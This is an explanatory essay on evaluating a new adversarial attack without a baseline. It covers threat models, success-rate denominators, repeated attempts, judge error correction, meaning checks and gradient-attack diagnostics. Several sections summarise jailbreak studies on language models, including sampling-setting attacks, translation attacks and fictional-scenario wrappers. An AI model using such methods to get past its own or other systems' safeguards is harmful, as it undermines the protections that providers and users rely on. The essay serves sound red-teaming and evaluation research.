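# Validating a new adversarial attack when there is no existing method to compare it with

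## What a new attack has to show, and what a missing baseline takes away

An adversarial example is an input deliberately made or altered so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong or unwanted output. The procedure that produces such inputs is called an attack, or adversarial example generator, and the target is the model or system that the attack is meant to make fail. Early attacks slipped spam past filters. In the 2010s researchers found that tiny changes to the pixels of a photograph could make an image classifier mislabel it. The field has since turned to large language models, although Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that the image problem is still largely unsolved.

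Researchers usually argue that a new attack is strong by showing that it scores higher than an older attack, the baseline, under the same conditions. The first attack on a new kind of model, input or goal has no baseline. How much that matters depends on what the researchers want to claim, and a paper on a new attack tends to make several claims.

### An invented example and its threat model

Suppose an office uses a classifier to send each incoming document to one of its departments. A researcher builds a generator that changes up to five words in a document to make the classifier send it to the wrong department, and she tests it on 1,000 documents. Before any changes, the classifier routes 900 of them correctly and misroutes the other 100. The example and any results given for it are invented.

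She first has to state a threat model, which *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) describes as a set of assumptions about the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Her attack is untargeted, meaning it succeeds if the classifier assigns the document to any wrong department. (A targeted attack would have to get the document assigned to one particular department.) The attacker can submit documents and see the classifier's score for each department, but can't see its internal parameters, so this is a black-box attack. If the attacker had the parameters, it would be a white-box attack.

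Specifying what the attacker may do to the document takes more thought. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) sort the possibilities, from changes no human could detect to any input at all. The routing attack belongs to their content-preserving category. A reader may notice the edits, but the document must keep its meaning and still belong in the same department. The perturbation budget, which limits how much of the input the attack may change, is five words. A separate compute budget limits how many times the attack may query the classifier.

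Without these limits, the claim "this router can be fooled" is worthless, since anyone can misroute a complaint by replacing it with an invoice. Carlini and colleagues likewise argue that, without a threat model, a claim about a defence is often either impossible to falsify or trivially false. In the routing case, a wrong department is easy to recognise and five words are easy to count. Rando and colleagues argue that attacks on language models no longer have such a clear measure of success or such a clear limit on the attacker, because whether an answer is "harmful" is a matter of judgement and researchers almost always let the attacker type anything.

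### Two formal goals

Write $x$ for a document, $y$ for its correct department, $f$ for the classifier and $D(x,x')$ for the number of words that differ between the original and the altered version $x'$. Carlini and colleagues give two standard ways of turning "make it fail" into mathematics. One asks for the largest loss within a perturbation budget $\epsilon$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{x':\,D(x,x')\le\epsilon} L(f(x'),y)\right]$$

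The loss $L$ is a number that grows as the classifier's output moves away from the right answer, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over documents. The other asks for the smallest change that causes a failure:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\min_{x':\,f(x')\neq y} D(x,x')\right]$$

In the example both searches run only over edits that keep the document's meaning, a condition that counting words does nothing to enforce.

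*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for attacks on image classifiers, calls the two families fixed-budget and minimum-norm attacks. Minimum-norm results can be converted into fixed-budget ones. If the smallest misrouting edit found for a document is three words, the attack succeeds on it at a budget of five and fails at a budget of two. Recording that smallest number for every document therefore gives the success rate at every budget, and the median is the budget at which half the attempts succeed. Loss is less directly tied to success, because a high average can come from a few documents that the classifier gets very wrong. Researchers testing an attack that maximises loss therefore still have to count its successes and failures.

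An attack's success rate depends on which inputs are in the denominator. Suppose the generator misroutes 540 of the 900 documents that the classifier had handled correctly. The attack success rate, the share of eligible inputs on which the attack meets the stated criterion, is 540/900, or 60%. Robust accuracy, the share of all inputs that the target still handles correctly under attack, is 360/1,000, or 36%. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) uses these two denominators. The two figures add up to 100% only when the target makes no mistakes on unaltered inputs, as *RobustBlack* (2024) notes. Cinà and colleagues instead divide by all inputs and define robust accuracy as one minus the success rate. Their method also counts the 100 documents the classifier had already misrouted as successes, so the same run would have a success rate of 64%.

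### Why a success and a failure carry different weight

One valid misrouted document proves that the classifier has a failure of the stated kind. A failed search proves much less, because there may be no five-word edit that would have misrouted that document, or there may be one that the generator missed. *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) notes that after a failed search, nobody knows whether an example will turn up later.

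The consequence for the measured rates follows in two lines. Let $V$ be the set of documents, among the 900, that at least one permitted edit would misroute, and let $S$ be the set for which the generator found such an edit. Every member of $S$ belongs to $V$, so

$$\frac{|S|}{900}\le\frac{|V|}{900}.$$

The measured success rate is a lower bound on vulnerability, so accuracy measured under attack is an upper bound on true robust accuracy. A stronger attack tightens this bound. With 540 successes, the true robust accuracy on this test set could be anywhere from 0 to 36%. The bound holds only if every counted success is valid. If 50 of the altered documents do belong in the department that received them, the attack has shown only 490 failures. The bound also applies only to these documents.

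Exhaustive search would close the gap, but it is rarely possible. There are about 2.5 billion ways to choose five words from a 200-word document, and with 20 candidate replacements for each word, there are about eight quadrillion possible edits. Random testing is a poor substitute. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure in a system that fails one time in a billion.

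*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) attacked published defences for image classifiers with a search method that does not rely on the model's gradients (the slopes that most white-box attacks use to choose how to change the input). One defence had kept 75% accuracy under the attack used in its original evaluation, but its accuracy fell to zero under the new attack. Another fell from 75% to below 10%. The earlier attacks had missed most of the failures, which could not be seen from the 75% figures alone.

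A success rate depends on both the strength of the attack and the vulnerability of the target. A generator that misroutes 4% of documents may be excellent if only 4% can be misrouted within the rules, while one that misroutes 60% may be mediocre if every document is vulnerable. Researchers usually begin to separate these effects by running a second attack on the same target.

### Six claims, and the one a baseline was for

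Papers often let a single success rate carry all of the following claims, given here as the routing researcher might make them:

1. Failures exist: some permitted edit misroutes some document.
2. The method causes them: five arbitrary word changes would not have done as well.
3. Each part contributes: the step that picks which words to change and the step that picks their replacements both add something.
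4. The attack is close to the strongest possible under its threat model.
5. It beats the alternatives.
6. It works on other targets, such as another office's classifier.

A paper can show that failures exist with one checked example and no baseline. The field also rewards this claim most readily. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, observes that defence papers implicitly make a universal claim while attack papers need only show that a failure exists, and that applying a known technique to a new target can be enough for a contribution. That standard is reasonable if the paper claims only that failures exist.

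A baseline directly supports the claim that a new attack beats the alternatives, but this support is often weaker than it looks. Cinà and colleagues complain that each new attack outperforms its predecessors under a different experimental set-up. They scored attacks by how close they came to the best result that any attack in the benchmark had found. One attack scored 90.9% in its original code but about 26% in a popular software library, where it restarted its search five times instead of once and used up its queries. A new attack would have easily beaten the library's version.

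Beating a rival also doesn't show much about how close an attack is to the strongest possible one. A baseline can show that a new attack falls short of the strongest, but not that it matches it. If an older generator misroutes some of the 360 documents on which the new one failed, the new one missed attacks that work. If the older one misroutes none of them, both may have missed the same attacks. None of the attacks that Cinà and colleagues tested matched the combined best results of all of them on every target, and even those combined results are only the best anyone has found so far.

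A baseline can show whether an attack's method causes the failures only if the baseline is simple enough. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (Ngo, Alom and colleagues, 2026) re-tested published attacks on models that classify the nodes of a network, and added a naive attack that picks its changes from basic properties of the nodes, without using gradients or a stand-in for the target model. Against an undefended model on one dataset, with a budget of a single change, the naive attack caused 15.2% of nodes to be misclassified, compared with 23.5% to 34.5% for the published attacks. Against a defended model on the same data it reached 4.7%, and none of the six published attacks did better. Comparing any of those six only with one another could have produced a winner on the defended model without showing that its more sophisticated method gave no advantage over the naive attack.

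Comparing a new attack with a baseline can't show how much each part of the attack contributes, because two whole attacks differ in too many ways at once. A comparison on one classifier also doesn't show whether the attack works on others, no matter how many attacks are compared.

Without a baseline, therefore, researchers cannot make one of the six claims at all. They also lose a convenient way to catch an attack that falls short of the best, and some sense of how hard the target is. The other claims always needed their own evidence, which is easy to forget when comparing scores is a habit.

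### Three situations that go by the name "no baseline"

Sometimes nobody has built a method for the goal. In the routing example, we assume that no published generator, under any threat model, is designed to get documents misrouted. The paper should then drop the claim to beat the alternatives, because there are none.

More often, methods exist for the same goal but under a different threat model. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) sorted 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers by what the attacker can see and what data the attacker holds. In their grid, 12 of the 24 cells contain no published attack. A researcher working in an empty cell can truthfully write that no prior attack exists for the setting, but attacks from neighbouring cells may still be usable as baselines, with or without adaptation. Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024) order kinds of knowledge by whether an attacker could derive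 one from another, which helps identify the attacks that need adapting. For example, anyone who sees a classifier's scores can work out which label it chose, so an attack that needs only labels can run unchanged wherever scores are available. An attack that needs the model's parameters would have to be adapted if only scores were available.

Suya and colleagues found only one attack designed for classifiers that return just their top few scores. They improved it, but an existing attack that used only labels still mostly outperformed the improved version. They also found papers that had compared a new attack with baselines limited to a more restrictive threat model, and showed that the claimed advantage can disappear once the older method gets the same knowledge.

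In the last case, a suitable method exists but can't be run. Cinà and colleagues found programming errors in published attack code, including an original implementation that crashes unless every sample is already misclassified after the attack's first step. Closed models cause a similar problem because their owners update them without notice, so an old result may describe a system that no longer exists. These problems hinder comparison, but they are not evidence that the new attack is novel. The honest course is to name the method, explain what went wrong, and repair or rewrite it if feasible. Copying its published score into a table does not help, because that score was measured under different conditions.

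### Why advice for defences has to be turned round

Most published guidance on this kind of evaluation is about testing defences, because many published defences were later broken. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) reports that researchers who tailored attacks to individual defences got past more than 50 that leading venues had published. The 2019 guidance by Carlini and colleagues responds to that problem. Its long checklist includes one short passage on validating a new attack devised to test a particular defence, which advises trying the attack on models known to be insecure or deliberately built that way. Attack evaluation has had less attention, and *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025), a follow-up to AttackBench, judges that methods for evaluating attacks have not kept pace with the attacks themselves.

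A new attack's successes need the scrutiny that the checklist gives to failed attacks on a defence. The checklist focuses on failures because people proposing a defence hope for them, and attacks often fail through a correctable error. People proposing an attack hope for successes, so they have to check whether the altered document kept its meaning, whether random edits would also have worked, and whether the conditions were unusually favourable. As an example of favourable conditions, Zhang cites attacks that reconstruct private training data from the updates a model shares during training, which are often strongest when each update comes from a single training example.

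Some of the advice would mislead an attack's author who followed it unchanged. An evaluator testing a defence should run many attacks and count an input as broken if any of them breaks it, but when the aim is to test one attack, pooling the results hides which method succeeded. Someone testing a defence may also tune the attack on the very inputs under test, since every valid success counts against the defence however long it took to find. If the routing researcher tunes her generator on the same 900 documents until it reaches 60%, the 540 failures are still real, but 60% is no longer a fair estimate of how often the generator would succeed on new documents.

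## Defining success and checking that the outputs count

Before the routing researcher runs her generator, she should write down what counts as a success, which documents are eligible, which edits are allowed and how many tries the generator gets on each document. Each choice affects the success rate and is easy to adjust once the results are in. For example, if she planned to allow five words but the generator often needs a sixth, she may start to think a limit of six is reasonable.

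Her threat model already defines the goal (getting a document routed to any wrong department) and the permitted edits (up to five words, with the meaning and the correct department unchanged). She adds three rules. Only the 900 documents the classifier initially routed correctly are eligible, the generator may query the classifier a fixed number of times per document, and each document counts once, however many of its edits work.

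The eligible set depends on both the target model and the data. *AtomEval* (Cen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks that reword false claims to get them past automatic fact-checkers. Of 400 false claims, one fact-checking model correctly rejected 375 before any rewording and the other rejected 331, so the attack success rates against the two models have different denominators and cover slightly different claims.

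### What a success rate estimates

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat an attack success rate as an estimate of a population quantity, much as the survival rate in a clinical trial is an estimate for patients outside the trial. They work mainly with jailbreaks, which are attacks that get a language model to comply with requests it is supposed to refuse. In the simplest case the quantity is

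$$\alpha=\Pr_{P\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[s(L(\tau(P));P)=1\right].$$

Here $P$ is a request drawn from the population $\mathcal{D}$ of requests an attacker might make, $\tau(P)$ is the request after the attack has altered it, and $L$ is the model that responds. The function $s$ is the true success criterion, which equals 1 when the response really is a success. Researchers have a sample of requests in place of $\mathcal{D}$ and a judge in place of $s$. The judge is the person, rule or model that decides whether an output counts as a success.

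Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing success rates. Conceptual coherence requires that the population quantities behind the rates be worth comparing. A trial that compared three-year survival on the old treatment with two-year survival on the new one would fail this condition however many patients it enrolled. Measurement validity requires that the measured rates accurately reflect those quantities. A paper on a first attack has no earlier method to compare it with, but it will still compare the attack with controls, with variants of itself and across targets, so it must meet both conditions. Work that only tries to show that a failure exists doesn't need to meet them, because one checked example doesn't estimate a rate.

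A test can be invalid before the attack is run if some of its inputs are requests the model is allowed to answer, because getting answers to those doesn't show that the attack works. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at a published set of 160 supposedly forbidden requests. Without any attack, models had complied with 31% to 52% of them, and with over 80% in some categories. When the researchers read the ten requests in the category on political activities, they found one whose answer would clearly break the provider's policy, seven borderline cases and two that the policy plainly allowed.

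The routing test has a similar problem. Suppose the records wrongly list a legal complaint under billing, and the classifier also sends it to billing. An edit that makes the classifier send the complaint to the legal department would then count as a success, even though that is the correct department. The researcher should therefore check the recorded departments before she finalizes the eligible set.

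### How extra attempts raise the rate

Suppose each attempt on an input succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability $1-p$ and all $K$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^K$, so the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^K.$$

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p=0.01$, the chance of at least one success rises from 1% for one attempt to about 40% for 50 and 98% for 392, even though the attack hasn't improved.

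In 2023 Huang and colleagues introduced Generation Exploitation, an attack that leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how a language model picks its words. They reported a success rate of 89%, against 31% for Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an earlier attack that searches for a string to append to the request. Chouldechova and colleagues found that the 31% was based on one response per request. For the 89%, Generation Exploitation got eight responses under each of 49 settings, or 392 per request, and a scoring model picked the most promising one for the judge. Generation Exploitation may still be the better attack, but the 58-point gap can't establish that, because the two rates measure different quantities.

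To see whether the settings mattered, Chouldechova and colleagues ran the same 100 requests on two chat versions of Llama 2, Meta's open-weight model, and drew 49 responses per request under each setting. On the larger version, a single response succeeded about 20% of the time under almost every setting, with exceptions only at the highest temperatures (temperature controls how randomly the model chooses words). But the share of requests with at least one success in 49 tries rose steadily with temperature. On the smaller version, the single-response success rate also rose somewhat.

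The two rates can differ because very different sets of requests can have the same average success rate of 20%. If 20 requests out of 100 always succeed and the other 80 never do, 49 attempts at each request still give 20%. If every request succeeds one time in five, 49 attempts give almost 100%. Raising the temperature moved the model towards the second case. Many requests became less likely to succeed on any one attempt, but more of them went from practically no chance to a small one. Researchers therefore shouldn't put an average success rate into the formula, because the result will be too high unless all the inputs are equally hard.

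Chouldechova and colleagues then tried the set of 160 requests on the smaller Llama 2 model with no attack, sampling 50 responses to each at a high temperature. At least one response succeeded for 83% of the requests. An earlier study tested 17 jailbreaks on the same model, allowing around 50 attempts, and reported success rates of 88% for the best jailbreak and less than 60% for most. The two studies used different judges, so the comparison is rough, but it still shows why a control needs as many attempts as the attack.

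In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) reversed the ranking of two attacks by changing how many attempts each could make. They tested eight jailbreaks on three small open-weight models with 50 requests. On one model, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request succeeded on 64% of requests when it ran five separate searches of up to five rounds each. An attack that wraps the request in a fictional scenario succeeded on 32% with a single response. When both could produce at most five responses, the fictional attack succeeded on 66% and the rewriting attack on 16%.

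The limit on responses may not explain the whole reversal, because rewriting also lost four of its five starting points and the experiment can't separate the two effects. An equal number of responses also doesn't mean equal effort, since the rewriting attack makes extra model calls to revise the request and check for refusals. Nguyen and colleagues ran the full procedure once, so they don't claim the differences are statistically significant. They recommend reporting success across a range of budgets, which would have exposed the problem without a second experiment.

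Papers also differ in how they combine attempts, sometimes under the same name. If an attack has three templates that each work on a different third of the requests, its success rate is 33% when only the best template counts, but 100% when a request counts as a success if any template works on it. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers use "Top-1" for both calculations. They also found that many papers define their success rate ambiguously and leave the calculation out of their released code, so readers often can't tell which one a paper used.

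If the classifier in the routing example always gives the same answer to the same document, repeating a query gains nothing, so every attempt is a new edit. The generator also learns from the scores it receives, so its attempts aren't independent and the formula doesn't apply. The researcher can instead record the query at which the classifier first misrouted each document. This also gives her the success rate at every smaller query limit, provided a lower limit wouldn't have changed the search's steps.

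### When the judge makes mistakes

Nguyen and colleagues scored their jailbreaks with three judges. The simplest counted a response as a success if it contained no phrase from a list of refusal phrases. The second was a classifier trained on people's preferences between pairs of responses, and the third was a language model following written scoring instructions. An attack that translates requests into less widely used languages had success rates of 96.0%, 62.7% and 2.7% under the three judges, respectively. It ranked first of the eight attacks under the first two judges and last under the third.

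Reading the responses explained much of the gap. In 31 of 50 cases, one model had translated the request back into English instead of answering it, so its response contained neither a refusal nor any help. The language-model judge wasn't always the strictest, though. It gave the fictional-scenario attack a 37.3% success rate, while the trained classifier found no successes.

The judges also disagreed when there was no attack. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 unchanged requests to a Llama 2 model 100 times each. The share of requests with at least one apparent success was 100% when judged by refusal phrases, 80% when judged by the classifier and 50% when judged by the language model. One author read the responses informally and put the share at about 42%. The language model came closest to that figure, which suggests it was the most accurate of the three, but nobody has independently measured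 its accuracy on these responses.

If the researcher does know how often a judge errs, she can correct the rate. Let $q_1$ be the judge's sensitivity, the share of true successes it accepts, and $q_0$ its specificity, the share of true failures it rejects. If the true success rate is $\theta$, the judge will on average report

$$p=q_1\theta+(1-q_0)(1-\theta),$$

because it accepts some real successes and some failures. Solving for $\theta$ gives

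$$\theta=\frac{p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}.$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language-model judges. If a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.85 gives an observed success rate of 30%, the true rate is $(0.30+0.85-1)/(0.85+0.90-1)=0.15/0.75$, or 20%. In a batch of 1,000 outputs, 200 would be real successes. The judge would accept 180 of those and 120 of the 800 failures, for a total of 300.

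With the same judge, an attack that never worked would have a measured success rate of 15%. The judge overstates true rates below 60% and understates those above, so its errors make a weak new attack look stronger. The correction requires a judge that does better than chance, meaning that $q_0+q_1$ is above 1. When the sum is only slightly above 1, dividing by $q_0+q_1-1$ magnifies every error in the inputs. A negative corrected rate means either that the sample was unlucky or that the sensitivity and specificity are wrong for these outputs.

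Researchers estimate the two error rates by having people label a calibration set of outputs that the judge has also scored. The confidence interval has to account for uncertainty from both the calibration set and the test set. Lee and colleagues give an example with a sensitivity of 0.90, a specificity of 0.70 and an observed rate of 30%. Even with unlimited test outputs, narrowing the interval to less than ten percentage points takes about 200 labelled outputs.

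Those examples should come from the new attack. The correction still works if the proportion of successes differs between the calibration set and the test, but it fails if the judge makes mistakes at a different rate on the new outputs. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that a judge's accuracy depends heavily on the combination of attack and target model, and that good scores on ordinary data may not carry over. The risk is especially high for a first attack, because its outputs may be unlike any the judge has been tested on. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) likewise advises requiring researchers to justify sharing one calibration set across several models.

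A judge can be equally accurate on two systems and still report misleadingly different attack success rates for them. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, an attack's true success rate is 50% on each of two systems, and the judge labels 80% of the outputs from each correctly. On one system, most of the judge's errors are failures counted as successes, so it reports 60%. On the other, most are successes counted as failures, so it reports 46%. They also cite a published attack for which the choice of judge changed which model appeared more vulnerable. A rule-based judge put the success rate at 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge put it at 64% and 36%.

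Multiple attempts make a judge's false positives more serious. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that if a judge wrongly accepts 1% of failures and its errors are independent, it would count about 39.5% of inputs as successes after 50 attempts on each, even if every attempt had failed. This is the attempts formula with the judge's error rate in place of $p$. Researchers should therefore calibrate the judge on the whole procedure, including any step that selects the best of several outputs. If a judge also guided the attack's search, a separate judge should decide the final result where possible, because the search may have found outputs that the first judge accepts but that don't achieve the goal.

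### Checking that the original answer still holds

The router's output alone doesn't show whether an altered document was misrouted, because the alteration may have changed where the document belongs. Replacing one word in a letter can turn a request for a refund into a request for a job, and sending that letter to the personnel office is then correct.

*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) found that leading attacks on text classifiers often benefited from such changes. It re-examined TextFooler and GeneticAttack, two attacks that replace words with supposed synonyms. In one film review, TextFooler replaced "riveting" with "baffling", and the classifier's prediction changed from positive to negative. People rated whether the edits preserved the meaning on a scale from 1 to 5, where 4 meant "agree". TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack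 2.70.

The wording of the question mattered because two sentences that differ by one word look similar even if that word reverses the meaning. Earlier studies had often asked people how similar the two texts were. Morris and colleagues asked about meaning directly, then used the answers to tighten TextFooler's similarity thresholds. They also added a grammar checker. After these changes, people rated the edits at about 4 on average, but the attack's success rate fell from 85.0% to 13.9% on one set of film reviews and from 93.2% to 5.3% on a set of business reviews.

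The stricter test also changed which attack looked better. TextFooler had originally reported the higher success rate, but its apparent advantage came from looser constraints. Under identical constraints, GeneticAttack's search succeeded slightly more often (12.0% against 10.6% with strict constraints, and 95.0% against 91.1% with loose ones), though it needed at least 40 times as many queries. Researchers developing a first attack have no earlier paper's constraints to compare theirs with, so they can easily mistake the effect of loose constraints for that of a powerful search.

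Newer attacks have the same problem. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) reports human checks in which only 7% of the attack's altered texts kept their original meaning, while 63% changed it and 30% made no sense. The checked texts all came from one fact-checking dataset, and almost all targeted a single model trained to resist attacks, so the proportions may differ for other datasets and models. The paper suggests that the problem comes partly from the language model that supplied the replacement words, because it picks words that fit the sentence, including antonyms.

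Cen and colleagues found a more extreme case in 2026. They used two language models to reword false claims, then checked automatically whether each new version still made the original claim. One method, which removes or weakens details, got 294 of 375 eligible claims (78.40%) past a fact-checker, but only one of those (0.27% of the 375) still made the original false claim. Most of the others had dropped the detail that made the claim false.

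Standard automatic filters missed most of the invalid attacks. With the other language model doing the rewording, the same method had an apparent success rate of 41.07%, but the rate for valid attacks was 2.13%. Requiring the two versions to be similar, as measured by a common sentence-comparison model, lowered the apparent rate only to 40.27%. In another test, a fluency filter lowered the apparent rate from 90.03% to 89.43%, while the valid rate was 15.11%. Similarity and fluency scores can filter out nonsense, but they can't establish that the right answer is unchanged.

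Cen and colleagues' own check also makes mistakes. They had two experts label 400 pairs of original and reworded claims, and the experts agreed well, with a kappa of 0.84 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The automatic check matched the experts' final labels 87.5% of the time. According to the experts, about one in five of the rewordings it accepted were invalid, so even the valid success rates may be somewhat high. Researchers need to calibrate an automatic check as they would any other judge.

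People can do all the checking for 360 short documents. Two reviewers who don't know what the classifier decided should each read the altered version of every document and name the department it belongs in. They should then compare it with the original and say whether the meaning has changed. Both questions are necessary because an edit can keep the meaning and still change the correct label. Morris and colleagues give the example of changing "why" to "wherefore" when the classifier's task is to separate modern from older English.

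The researcher should also include some unaltered documents, to learn how often the reviewers disagree with the recorded department even without an attack. She should decide in advance how to settle disagreements between reviewers. If there are too many apparent successes to read, reviewers can check a random sample and estimate the share that is valid. Selecting the most convincing examples for the paper is not a substitute, because they are a poor guide to the rest.

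### The routing example worked through

Suppose the generator, following the researcher's written rules, gets the classifier to misroute 360 of the 900 eligible documents. (This invented figure replaces the 540 in the earlier illustration.) The reviewers then reject 72 of the edits because the altered document belongs in another department. They find nothing wrong with the other 288.

| What the researcher counts | Successes | Documents | Rate |
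|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All misrouted documents, including the 100 earlier errors | 460 | 1,000 | 46% |
| Eligible documents misrouted after an edit | 360 | 900 | 40% |
| Eligible documents misrouted after a valid edit | 288 | 900 | 32% |

The 40% figure leaves out the classifier's earlier errors but counts 72 documents as successes even though the classifier was right to change its answer. Without those successes, her rate is 32%, and she should report the 40% beside it so that readers can see how much the review removed. The 72 documents stay in the denominator because they were eligible and the generator failed to produce a valid edit for them. Dropping them would raise the rate to 288 out of 828, or about 35%.

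Some of those 72 documents may still be vulnerable. If the generator stopped as soon as the classifier misrouted a document, it never looked for a valid edit after finding an invalid one. Cen and colleagues took 40 invalid rewordings that had fooled a fact-checker and had a language model repair them. All 40 then passed the validity check, and nine still fooled the fact-checker. The routing researcher could let her generator continue after a reviewer rejects an edit, but she would have to set that rule before the run and count the extra queries against the same limit.

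## Checking that the attack runs as intended

The routing researcher's 32% success rate could mean that most documents are hard to misroute with five words, or that her generator has a bug. If earlier generators had reached 60% on the same classifier, she would suspect her code. She has no earlier scores, but she knows how a working attack should behave when it is allowed more words, more time or more information. Carlini and colleagues based several items in their 2019 checklist on such expectations.

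She should run the same checks on any simpler methods and cut-down variants that she later compares with the generator. Researchers tend to look for bugs that lower their own attack's score, but they have little reason to look for bugs that lower a control's score, because those make the attack look better by comparison.

### Larger and unlimited perturbation budgets

An attack that may change five words may also change only four, so success should not fall as the perturbation budget grows. The researcher can check this by plotting success rate against budget, provided she runs the generator separately at each budget. If she instead takes the smallest edit found for each document in a single run and counts how many fit within each budget, the curve can't fall however badly the search works, so this method is fine for reporting results but doesn't test the attack.

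Suppose that, before the reviewers' check, separate runs misroute 369 of the 900 eligible documents with up to four words changed and 360 with up to five. (These figures are invented.) At least nine documents have a permitted edit that the five-word search missed. The cause may be a coding error, such as always changing five words even when the fifth change undoes the effect of the others. It may also be the query limit, because a five-word search has far more edits to try with the same number of queries. Starting the five-word search from the best four-word edit should remove the drop, though she has to count the queries used to find that edit. She should use the unreviewed figures here because changing a fifth word can also spoil a document's meaning, which would lower the valid rate even if the search were working.

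An attack on an image classifier should succeed on every input when there is no limit on how much it can change the image, if only by turning the image into one of another class. If it fails on any, something is wrong with the attack. Carlini and colleagues point out that an attacker who can shift every pixel by half the brightness range can turn any image solid grey, and no classifier can then do better than guess. Since the success rate without a limit should be 100%, the useful number to report is the size of the change the attack needed.

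In the routing test, lifting the word limit isn't enough if the generator can only choose near-synonyms, which may never turn a complaint into an invoice. The researcher would also have to widen the list of replacements and drop the condition that the meaning stays the same. This version only tests whether the search can find a document that gets sent to the wrong department when one certainly exists, and the documents it produces don't count as adversarial examples.

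### More steps and fuller access

Many attacks on image classifiers follow the gradient. The Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM) takes one large step in the direction that should raise the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller ones:

$$x_{i+1}=\Pi\left(x_i+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(f(x_i),y)\right)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi$ brings the image back within the perturbation budget if a step takes it outside. PGD recalculates the gradient after every step, so it can change direction as it goes and should do better than FGSM.

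If many steps do worse than one, it helps to plot the success rate against the number of steps, averaged over many attempts, and the loss at each step for a single input. With the loss defined as before, the loss curve should mostly rise (many papers reverse the sign, and then it should fall). If it jumps up and down, a smaller step size may help. If it is flat from the start, the gradient probably gives the attack no direction to follow.

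The attack's success rate should level off as the number of steps increases. Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of steps. If the success rate still rises, the attack needed more steps. At a commonly used perturbation budget, they expect image attacks with full access to the model to level off within 100 or 1,000 steps, while black-box attacks can take more than 100,000 queries. The success rate can also level off because the search is stuck, so they advise running it from random starting points and say that using at least ten has worked well.

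When the threat model limits queries, an attack can fail the doubling test without being faulty. Suppose doubling the queries would raise the share of misrouted documents from 40% to 55%. The 40% is the right rate for an attacker held to the original limit, but it understates how many documents are vulnerable.

The last comparison is between levels of access. An attacker with the model's parameters can do everything a black-box attacker can, so a white-box attack should succeed at least as often. When an attack without gradients does better, the usual explanation is gradient masking, meaning that the model's gradients are missing or misleading even though adversarial examples exist. Carlini and colleagues recommend comparing the attacks input by input, then looking for something in common among the inputs where only the weaker attack succeeded. The same applies if random changes find failures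 that the attack missed. The routing researcher's attacker can't see the parameters, but if she trained the classifier herself, she can build a white-box version of the generator for testing.

A weak attack can pass all of these checks. If the generator's list of replacement words is poor, its success rate may still rise with the budget and level off with more queries, even when a better list would have doubled it. Passing shows that the attack behaves consistently, as a strong attack should, but not that it is strong. Carlini and colleagues warn that the items on their checklist are "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation. They think some completely ineffective defences would probably satisfy every item, and they note that some of the strongest defences known in 2019 did not.

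### Six ways a gradient attack fails

A curve with the wrong shape shows that there is a fault, but the researcher still has to find it. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio et al., 2021) identifies six faults in gradient-based attacks and gives an automatic test for each. The tests were meant to be easier to apply than written guidance, because papers published after the 2019 checklist had still overstated the robustness of 13 defences.

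| Fault | How to detect it | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Vanishing or unavailable gradient | The gradient is zero, or computing it returns an error | Substitute a usable gradient for the part of the model that blocks it |
| Noisy gradient | The loss differs by 10% or more, on average, at 100 random points very close to the input | Average the loss over many random variations |
| Discarded success | The attack returns a failed input although an earlier step succeeded | Return the best input found at any step |
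| Unfinished search | The best loss so far still moved by at least 1% of its full range in the last ten steps | Take more steps or larger ones |
| Attack on the wrong model | The input fools the stand-in used for the search but not the target | Build every part of the target into the search |
| Stuck search | The attack fails even with an unlimited perturbation budget | Change the loss |

The order of the tests saves work. Pintor and colleagues run the first two on a handful of inputs before the full attack, because either fault would make the full run pointless. They check the next three after the full attack and repeat it on the affected inputs. If the attack still fails and no other test has found a fault, they try the unlimited budget. The last two repairs are hard to automate because someone has to understand the target well enough to design a better loss.

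The usual fix for a blocked gradient is Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The attack runs the blocking component normally to get the model's output, but computes the gradient as if the component left its input unchanged. This works well for components that alter an image only slightly, such as a noise filter.

Pintor and colleagues tried the tests on published defences, using 100 images for each. One classifier's final layer had made the gradient numerically useless, and using the scores from just before that layer cut its accuracy under attack from 95% to 1%. The accuracy of a group of networks fell from 48% to zero when the attack took 100 steps instead of the original ten. Another defence compressed each image before classifying it, but its original evaluation had attacked the network without the compression. Including that step cut accuracy from 74% to 1%. The tests also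 found no faults in two sound evaluations, even though one of those models kept 48% of its accuracy, so a low attack success rate alone doesn't make an evaluation fail.

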